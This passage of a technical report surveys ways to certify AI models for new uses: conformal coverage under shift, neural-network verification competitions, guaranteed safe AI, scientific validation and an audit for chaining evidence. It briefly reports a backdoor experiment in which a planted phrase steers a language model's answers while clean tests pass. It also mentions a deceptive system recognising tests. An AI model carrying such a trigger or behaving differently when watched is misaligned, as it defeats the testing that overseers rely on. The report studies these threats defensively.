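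*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) measures how coverage changes over time, against a target of 90%. The paper studies the "competence envelope", the conditions under which both a model's predictions and the explanations of them are reliable. Its classifiers predicted which Telegram messages about war people would forward most, and which Reddit posts about climate would get the most engagement.

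| Data | Early coverage | Later coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegram, simple classifier | 93% (January 2026) | 82% (May 2026) |
| Telegram, small language model | 89% (first month) | 81% (five months later) |
| Reddit, simple classifier | 94% (2019) | 85% (2023) |

In the first row, the miss rate rose from 7% to 18% in four months, and the share of confident wrong answers rose from 2% to 9%. What people find interesting changes quickly, especially in a war, so margins may last longer in other applications. Four other types of model lost about as much coverage on the Telegram data, so choosing a different type wouldn't have prevented the loss.

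Shakhovska and colleagues also trained the language model on data with a planted phrase. On clean test data, it had the same coverage as an unaltered model. When they added the phrase to new messages, the altered model gave the attacker's preferred answer up to 99% of the time, compared with 39% for the unaltered one. They conclude that developers must also inspect how a model reaches its answers. The experiment shows that output tests can miss such a fault completely, though inspection might miss other faults.

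One of the two common remedies for shift is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In the video study, this fully restored coverage when the researchers moved from one dataset to another, but it didn't help in the opposite direction, because the calibration data lacked some kinds of cases found in the new data.

The other remedy is adaptive conformal inference, which *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) credits to Gibbs and Candès. It widens the margins after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. For a 90% target, a miss changes the setting that controls the margins nine times as much as a success does. This keeps average coverage near the target over the long run, but a weather service could have 90% coverage over a year and still miss every day in the week of a flood. The service also has to learn the actual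 outcomes soon enough to adjust the margins.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), output = h₁ + h₂

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier first calculates that each of the two units is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove this, because it allows for both units being 1 at once, which can't happen.

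The verifier therefore splits the region at zero. When x is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1. When x is positive, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1. The output is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. In a large network, the number of possible splits can double with each additional unit, so the best verifiers avoid most of them by using tighter limits.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table shows some of its results.

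| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, which classifies photos | 138 million | Limited pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| Image generator joined to a checking network | Up to 68 million | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 |
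| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten safety rules | 186 of 186 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a proof about it is feasible. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and its proofs covered changes to a single pixel in some cases and to every pixel in others. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify, partly because their operations are more complicated and partly because the easy problems had been removed from their test.

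Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs checking because the designers had removed most of the problems with known violations, so a verifier that wrongly reported a proof would rarely lose points. On other tests, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

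For a language model, the regions are still very small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 short samples, it certified that the next token would stay the same when the numbers representing the text changed by up to 0.002. Replacing one word with another would require a larger change. The result is also weaker than a strict proof because the method depends on a safety factor, which the researchers raised until their tests found no errors.

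A proof about small changes to one photo usually doesn't cover the next photo. The ACAS Xu proofs are more useful because the network has only five inputs, so one proof can cover a wide range of encounters between aircraft. Similarly, a verifier might prove that a weather network never predicts negative rainfall, even for storms stronger than any in its training data. It couldn't prove that the forecasts are accurate, because no formula gives the correct rainfall.

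The same difficulty makes this kind of proof unsuitable for open-ended tasks. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is right about the world. A program can prove that a legal brief supports 82.3% of its claims under a given scoring rule. Proving that the brief is legally sound would require a formal description of the law and the facts.

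A proof can cover a combination of models if the verifier treats the connected models as one network. In the table's image generator example, the second network estimates the distance, so the proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong about the picture. Sasaki (2026) reports on a companion competition for verifying networks together with a mathematical model of the physical system they control. Such a proof applies to the real system only as far as the mathematical model is accurate.

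### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to much more capable AI. A "guaranteed safe" system would have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a limit on the probability that it doesn't

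They mainly argue that testing can't give enough confidence when failure would be catastrophic. Tests may miss rare failures, a deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested, and powerful AI is likely to create situations unlike any in the tests. They point out that society already requires quantitative safety evidence for aircraft and nuclear power plants. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

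*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach and names Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson as its most substantive critics. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers formally verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but software faults account for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, and the proof didn't cover the rest.

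A reader of Dickson's essay objected in a comment that the proposals include much narrower proofs, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, because checking a sequence against a list doesn't require simulating the human body. But such a proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

AI may help more with writing verification programs than with writing accurate world models, which seems harder. Claude Opus 4.8, directed by two researchers for two months, did most of the work on the program that came second in the verification competition. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote 135 formal models of games. All but one passed an automatic validity check, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The others often contained invented rules, and a correct proof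 based on an invented rule could show a dangerous action to be safe.

The critics are right that a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model, and even the models of games were mostly wrong. The approach looks most promising for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers can already describe well. For general-purpose AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as hard to build.

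### How engineers check scientific models

In science and engineering, developers usually have equations to check a model against. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the established sequence of checks and adapts it to learned models.

Code verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers invent a solution, work out which problem it solves, and give that problem to the program. They then make the grid finer and measure how the error changes. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should divide the error by four. If the error only halves, the code may have a bug.

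Solution verification estimates the error on a realistic problem whose exact answer nobody knows. Suppose a method gives a maximum stress of 10.4 on a coarse grid and 10.1 on a grid with half the spacing. If halving the spacing reduces the error by a factor of four, the remaining error is about a third of the difference, or 0.1, so the exact answer is close to 10.0. Ordinary test scores don't provide this check on physical scale.

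These two steps are followed by validation against independent observations and by uncertainty quantification, which combines the known sources of error into a range for the final prediction.

Learned models fit awkwardly into the first two steps. For most neural networks, no theory predicts how fast the error should fall with more data or a larger network, and training can get stuck at a mediocre solution. Jakeman and colleagues therefore recommend training the model repeatedly with different samples of data and different random seeds, and reporting how much the error varies. They consider a single score on held-out data insufficient. Their 16 recommendations fall into four groups:

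| Group | Number | What developers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem definition | 4 | State the purpose and prior knowledge; define the conditions for each stage of checking and for use; choose the outputs that matter; justify the model's structure |
| Verification | 2 | Test the code on idealised problems; test accuracy on realistic ones |
| Validation | 3 | Calibrate the model with probabilities; compare it with the requirements of its use; quantify the uncertainty of its predictions |
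| Continuous credibility building | 7 | Document the data, its processing and the choice of hyperparameters; measure sensitivity to training choices; test the software and make results reproducible; compare alternative models; explain how the model makes predictions |

Jakeman and colleagues illustrate calibration, validation and prediction with a glacier in Greenland. Researchers might calibrate a model on the speed of the ice surface, validate it on changes at the glacier's edge over the past decade, and use it to predict how much ice will remain in 2100. That prediction extrapolates to a longer period and a warmer climate, so good validation results don't establish its accuracy. Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate how wrong the structure of a purely learned model may be under new conditions. Their recommendations would make that gap visible,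 but they haven't tested whether following the recommendations improves predictions.

### Testing connections and monitoring use

When one model feeds another, the most informative test uses the first model's real outputs. The flood agency could run its rainfall model on past storms, then run the river model twice on each storm, once with measured rainfall and once with the forecast. Comparing the two results would show how much accuracy the river model loses on real forecasts, including those within the permitted 5 millimetres. It might lose accuracy because the forecasts smooth out the short bursts of rain that cause floods.

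The formally valid game models still contained invalid rules, so checking the format of the data at the connection isn't enough. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a stricter check for AI agents, in which a proof checker confirms stated conditions before and after each action. This catches any violation of those conditions but can miss violations of conditions that nobody thought to state. Assume-guarantee contracts have the same limitation.

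Saved outputs can be used to test a one-way chain of models. If the models respond to each other, a change in one alters what the other sends next, so the test has to run the whole system. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can also persist in a system's memory and updates. A short test may end before these errors cause harm.

After release, operators can supplement the regular grading of random samples by monitoring the inputs for change, which doesn't require correct answers. Shakhovska and colleagues built such a monitor, and on the Reddit data its warnings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the classifier's later error. Letting the classifier decline to answer when the monitor gave a warning cut errors by 28%. The monitor followed one classifier as conditions moved further from its training data, while the pandemic study, in which detecting a shift was little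 help in predicting the damage, compared different models under the same shift. An operator can therefore use a monitor to decide when to grade more outputs, but the same warning level may not mean the same loss of performance for every model.

Monitoring also can't replace testing when a single failure would be a disaster. Operators would have to grade about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

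The table summarises what each method assumes and which changes it covers. It includes pre-registered forecasts because the other methods can't predict a larger model's performance before the model is trained.

| Method | Main assumption | Changes covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random trials (3/n) | Same system and same mix of cases | None without new trials; trials of a combined system cover its composition |
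| Conformal prediction | Old and new cases are exchangeable | None without recalibration; reweighting can cover a new mix of familiar cases |
| Neural network verifier | Somebody can state the property and region exactly | Any input in the region, including new physical scales; composition if the proof includes every model |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model includes everything relevant | Any domain or composition that the world model describes correctly |
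| Engineering sequence | Errors shrink predictably, and validation resembles use | Physical scale, within the range that the checks support |
| Interface tests | Saved outputs resemble future ones | Composition, for the versions tested |
| Assume-guarantee contracts | Every stated assumption holds in use | Composition, including replacement parts that meet the same contract |
| Pre-registered forecasts | The larger model follows the same recipe | Computational scale |
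| Monitoring | Operators notice failures in time to act | Any change, but only after it has happened |

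## Joining separate results into a case for a new use

An organisation that wants to use a model in a new way rarely has one study that covers all of that use. It may have a benchmark score from the developer, a test of a related product, and figures on how many mistakes its staff catch. Reynolds points out that good evidence for each of two inferences isn't automatically good evidence for the two in sequence.

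Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that finds its own sources. Multiplying the remaining 10% by 1% to get a 0.1% error rate for reviewed memos would be a mistake, because the benchmark didn't test search and the review study counted only fabricated citations. If the product's search misses a decisive case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers aren't told to look for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both original figures are true. The vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations made a similar mistake when they inferred the accuracy of the answers from the quality of a database.

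### Why the same results fit rival predictions

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

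Goodman called a description "projectible" if it is suitable for extending to new cases. According to the reference entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, a method that lets people extend any regularity they find will always let them extend grue-like ones too. Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions that people have used successfully in past predictions.

Rival descriptions of an AI model can all be reasonable, unlike "grue", which nobody would seriously use. A model with a high score on a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about supplied texts, or only at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions imply different results when the model has to find the current law itself. A thousand more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which description is right, just as more data from the coarse grid couldn't distinguish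 the operators in Subedi and Tewari's proof. Removing the supplied texts would help much more, because the descriptions then imply different results.

### Comparing results field by field

Reynolds proposes an audit to find such gaps. The evaluator writes down a claim that observations could contradict and splits it into steps. At both ends of every step, the evaluator fills in the five fields introduced earlier (object, population, conditions, outcome and period), then checks whether each step ends where the next one begins. In the legal example, they don't meet in any field:

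| Field | Benchmark study | Review study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | A language model | A product that combines a model with a legal database |
| Population | Questions written for a test | Routine requests from lawyers |
| Conditions | The test supplies the texts | The product searches for sources |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Fabricated citations caught in review |
| Period | One version, tested in March | A later version, tested in September |

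Each difference needs its own evidence, either that it doesn't matter or of how much it changes the result.

Even if every field matches, the conclusion may not transfer. Suppose two systems draft answers to the same 100 requests, and a second study measures how many of their defective drafts reviewers catch. Overall, reviewers catch 36 of 40, or 90%.

| System | Defective drafts | Typical defect | Caught | Final defects predicted from the 90% average | Actual final defects |
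| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High benchmark score | 10 | Missing case | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Low benchmark score | 30 | Invented citation | 30 | 3 | 0 |

The average rate makes the high-scoring system look better after review, when it is actually worse. The correct calculation is

P(final defect | score) = P(defective draft | score) × P(review misses it | defective draft, score)

For the high-scoring system, this is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. The review study's average doesn't take the score into account, and using it changes the last term from 0.40 to 0.10. That is safe only if the score gives no further information about whether reviewers will catch a defect.

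Reynolds accepts that "defective draft" was too coarse a category, and that separate categories for missing cases and invented citations would have revealed a mismatch and are a way to fix the problem. But somebody has to suspect that the type of defect matters before they can record it, so people filling in the five fields still need to know how the systems fail.

Finally, the evaluator marks each step as supported, defeated or unresolved, using a rule chosen before the results are in. A step is unresolved when the evidence is missing or too imprecise to decide, so it does not count as weak support.

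### Chains, agreement and replacement

Results form a chain only when the outcome predicted in one study is the predictor used in the next. For instance, one study might use benchmark scores to predict defects in drafts, and another might use defects in drafts to predict defects after review.

Other results merely agree with each other. Jung and colleagues (2026), cited by Reynolds, gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. Scores for sexism and racism were correlated (0.47), as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But this agreement didn't mean that the questionnaires predicted behaviour. Ranking the models by questionnaire score didn't reproduce their ranking on matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

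A direct test of the new use can also replace an earlier result, as when a law firm grades its own reviewed memos. But this doesn't confirm the benchmark, because one product has only one benchmark score. Finding out whether higher scores go with fewer defects would require testing several systems on the same requests.

### The legal research case

Reynolds works through an invented example in which an employment-law group in Ontario considers a product that searches its database and drafts one-page memos. The group wants to use it for two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer will check every memo line by line.

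The group develops its instructions and grading rules on older files, then tests the product on 200 later requests of each type, with no more than one from any client file. Before anyone sees the product's memos, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo should cite. The testers also add similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the product's search results and have it draft every memo again. A memo is defective if it contains a citation that doesn't match any source, cites a passage that doesn't support the claim, or omits a listed authority.

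A use counts as supported if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective memos after review is below 3% and every citation in the final memos leads to a source. It counts as defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or any citation does not lead to a source. Otherwise, it is unresolved.

| Request | Search results | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective after review | 95% bound on defect rate | Status |
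| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | Ordinary | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice | Irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

Separating the two types of request makes a large difference. With ordinary search results, review reduced the number of defective memos by 79%, from 90 to 19. Applying that average to each type would predict 8 defective memos on termination clauses and 11 on notice periods, but the actual numbers were 1 and 18.

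Eight more requests with no further defects would have brought the unresolved result's upper bound just below 3%. However, a firm that keeps adding requests until it passes can no longer claim 95% confidence. Testing four uses also raises the chance of wrongly approving at least one, to as much as 20%. Reynolds advises firms that want protection against this to set stricter bounds in advance.

The evidence supports the result only for termination-clause requests of the tested kind, with the same version of the product and the same review. Nobody has tested a later version, so the result may not hold for one. Even for the tested version, finding no dead citation in 200 memos is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. The firm still has to decide whether a 3% defect rate is acceptable and whether using the product is better than working without it.

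### What an average can erase

A developer's report can break the chain by leaving out details that a later step needs. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions, then adds irrelevant text to the questions and tests it again. Reynolds compares three possibilities in which the average score stays exactly the same:

| Case | What happens to the questions | Average change | Average size of change |
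| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No score changes | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | No score changes, but the model does very badly on ten questions both times | 0 | 0 |

The average change is the same in all of these cases. The average size of the changes, ignoring direction, is different in B but the same in A and C. A customer whose work resembles the ten bad questions in C needs the scores on individual questions.

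Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found a counterpart to Case B in real data when they added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 combinations of models and benchmarks. The median change in average score was 0.7 percentage points, while the median size of the changes on individual questions was 6.8 points. Case C comes from a simulation in which Reynolds set the expected loss on the worst tenth of questions to 0.80. A measure of how much the worst-changing questions deteriorated was 0.0013, while a measure of the loss itself was 0.79. The simulation shows that the two measures can differ this much, but not how often they do in published evaluations.

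### What existing theory already covers

One could object that educational testing solved this problem long ago. Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that anyone who uses a test score should state every inference and assumption between the answers and the proposed use. Validation then means judging whether that argument is coherent and complete, and whether its assumptions are plausible. A complete argument would already include the assumptions that connect one study to the next.

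Reynolds agrees that Kane's theory has no gap, but replies that Kane's rule that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link applies only if the results form a chain. With AI, different organisations often produce the results, and somebody else combines them later. The audit gives that person a procedure for checking the connections.

This is a fair defence, but it means the audit's value depends on how well it works in practice, and Reynolds hasn't tested whether evaluators who use it find more errors than those who don't. An evaluator can also fill in every field and still use a poor standard for correct answers, or keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes.

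For claims about cause and effect, Reynolds defers to causal transportability, a stronger method developed by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim. It uses diagrams that mark where two settings differ to determine whether experiments in one and observations in the other are enough to calculate an effect in the second. Suppose an experiment finds that a model's alerts speed up treatment by 40 minutes on busy wards and 10 minutes on quiet ones. In a hospital with half its patients on each kind of ward, the average is 25 minutes. If another hospital differs only in having 20% of its patients on busy wards, the effect there is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 minutes. If its doctors also respond differently to alerts, this calculation fails and the hospital needs its own evidence. The method can be used to identify the missing evidence, but only if the diagram is correct, which depends on knowledge of both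 hospitals.

### Who can supply the evidence

No single organisation has all the evidence needed to make the case for a new use. The developer knows the exact version of the model, what it was trained on, which test questions were new to it, and how it did on each question. The customer knows which cases arrive, what its staff do with the model's output, and whether errors cause harm.

Reynolds therefore divides the work between developers and customers. Developers should keep results for individual questions, along with the prompts, settings and grading decisions, and should say which changes to the product make the results obsolete. If the data are confidential, an independent auditor could check them instead. Customers should sample their own cases and measure the final result of their procedures. They also need notice of updates from developers, who in turn need to hear about failures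 that their tests missed.

If a developer won't reveal what changed or let a customer keep the tested version, the customer can't assume that the old results still hold. It may have to approve a narrower use or none. Small organisations can start with less evidence. A law firm could check the product on a modest number of closed cases, then run it beside ordinary work without relying on it. This would justify only a limited use, because these checks might not reveal rare failures.

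### Recommendations for scientific models

The US Department of Energy wants to use foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, for work on reactors, fusion and power grids. The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025) concludes that these models don't yet have an equivalent of the verification, validation and uncertainty quantification used for traditional simulations. The National Academies recommend that the department lead in developing such methods, prioritize collecting validation data, and set standards for documenting and reproducing models. They also expect AI to increase the need for physical experiments, because a simulation alone can't establish that a prediction is right.

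The evidence they ask for depends on the use:

| Use | Examples of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Exploratory science | Reproducible results that are consistent with physics |
| Regulatory decisions | Records of data and training decisions; calibrated estimates of uncertainty |
| Real-time control | Guaranteed response times on the actual hardware; tests of interventions; a safe fallback |

Before a model controls anything important, it should be tested with a simulator, then with the real control hardware, then beside the live system without authority to act. The tests should include interventions, such as an operator changing a setting, because a model can fit past observations and still mispredict what an action will do. If a model fails under some conditions, its operators can restrict it to other conditions or to an advisory role. The National Academies consider foundation models suitable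 for exploration and advice, but not yet for control, protection or licensing.

They also warn that companies often prevent rigorous checks by keeping model weights and training data secret. Reynolds describes the same division of evidence. A laboratory should therefore negotiate access before it builds a system around a company's model.

*Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, offers more practical recommendations. First released in May 2026, it is a draft from the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI. Generative AI wrote the first version of large parts of it from the research teams' documents, and the human authors are still checking its accuracy. It is therefore better evidence of what the department's researchers want than of what works.

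Britton and colleagues ask teams to test the whole loop from measurement to action, because a model that predicts logged data well may behave badly once its outputs affect the system. Laboratories that share a workflow should run common tests at each site instead of relying on a written standard. Teams that want a lot of computation should first report facts such as model size, amount of data, loss and computation used. For agents, Britton and colleagues recommend checking how much new cases differ from familiar ones and keeping a record of test cases, versions, judgments and outcomes. After a major change, teams should check whether the tests still cover the right cases and measure the right things, since rerunning the old benchmark is rarely enough.

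One example shows how a team can design a connection so that it needs less evidence. In a power-grid project, a fast learned model ranks possible failures, and a slower physics-based model recalculates the selected ones from scratch. The learned model's numerical errors therefore don't carry over into the final estimates. But if the learned model ranks a dangerous failure too low, the physics-based model never examines it, so the team still needs evidence about what the ranking misses.

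### A worked record

Suppose oceanographers retrain the weather network described at the beginning of this report to predict ocean currents. A coast guard wants to pass these forecasts to a second model that predicts where drifting boats will go. The claim is that next winter, in more than 90% of cases, a boat will be inside a predicted search area of 300 square kilometres after 24 hours.

The coast guard starts with two good results. The network predicted air temperature well, and the drift model predicted the paths of buoys well when it used measured currents. The record shows how much is missing:

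| Step | Fields that change | Evidence owed | Who can supply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From air temperature to currents | Object, population, conditions, outcome | Errors of the retrained network on current measurements that it didn't train on | Oceanographers |
| From the tested waters to the coast guard's | Population | Separate errors for offshore waters, coastal waters and storms | Oceanographers and coast guard |
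| From measured to forecast currents | Conditions | Drift predictions for the same cases with both kinds of input | Drift model's developer and coast guard |
| From buoys to boats | Population | Tests on boats, which catch more wind | Coast guard |
| From position errors to search areas | Outcome | The share of boats inside the predicted area | Coast guard |
| From past cases to next winter | Period, and object if either model changes | A test on the most recent winter; notice of updates; new tests after them | Both developers and coast guard |
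| From results to use | None; this is a decision | A comparison with the current search method, including costs and lives at risk | Coast guard |

The coast guard could test most of these steps together by running the connected models on recent cases in which a drifting boat carried a tracker. It decides in advance that the claim is supported if the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is below 10%, and defeated if the lower bound is above 10%. Imagine these results:

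| Conditions | Cases | Boats outside the search area | 95% bound on miss rate | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offshore, ordinary weather | 200 | 10 | At most 8.4% | Supported |
| Coastal, ordinary weather | 100 | 20 | At least 13.7% | Defeated |
| Storms | 15 | 0 | At most 18% | Unresolved |

The overall miss rate is 30 out of 315, or 9.5%, so the system would have appeared to meet its target in a report that gave only the average. The perfect record in storms is also too short to support the claim.

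This direct test replaces the temperature score and the buoy study as evidence for the claim, but testing the steps separately can still show what to fix. If the drift model misses only 4 of the 100 coastal boats when it uses measured currents, most of the problem lies in the forecasts of the currents, and the oceanographers should work on those first.

The offshore result applies to boats like those in the sample. If small dinghies rarely carry trackers, the claim remains unresolved for them. For other boats, if the system beats the current method offshore in ordinary weather, the coast guard could use it there and keep the current method near the coast and in storms. The coast guard would have to test the connected system again whenever either developer releases a new version.
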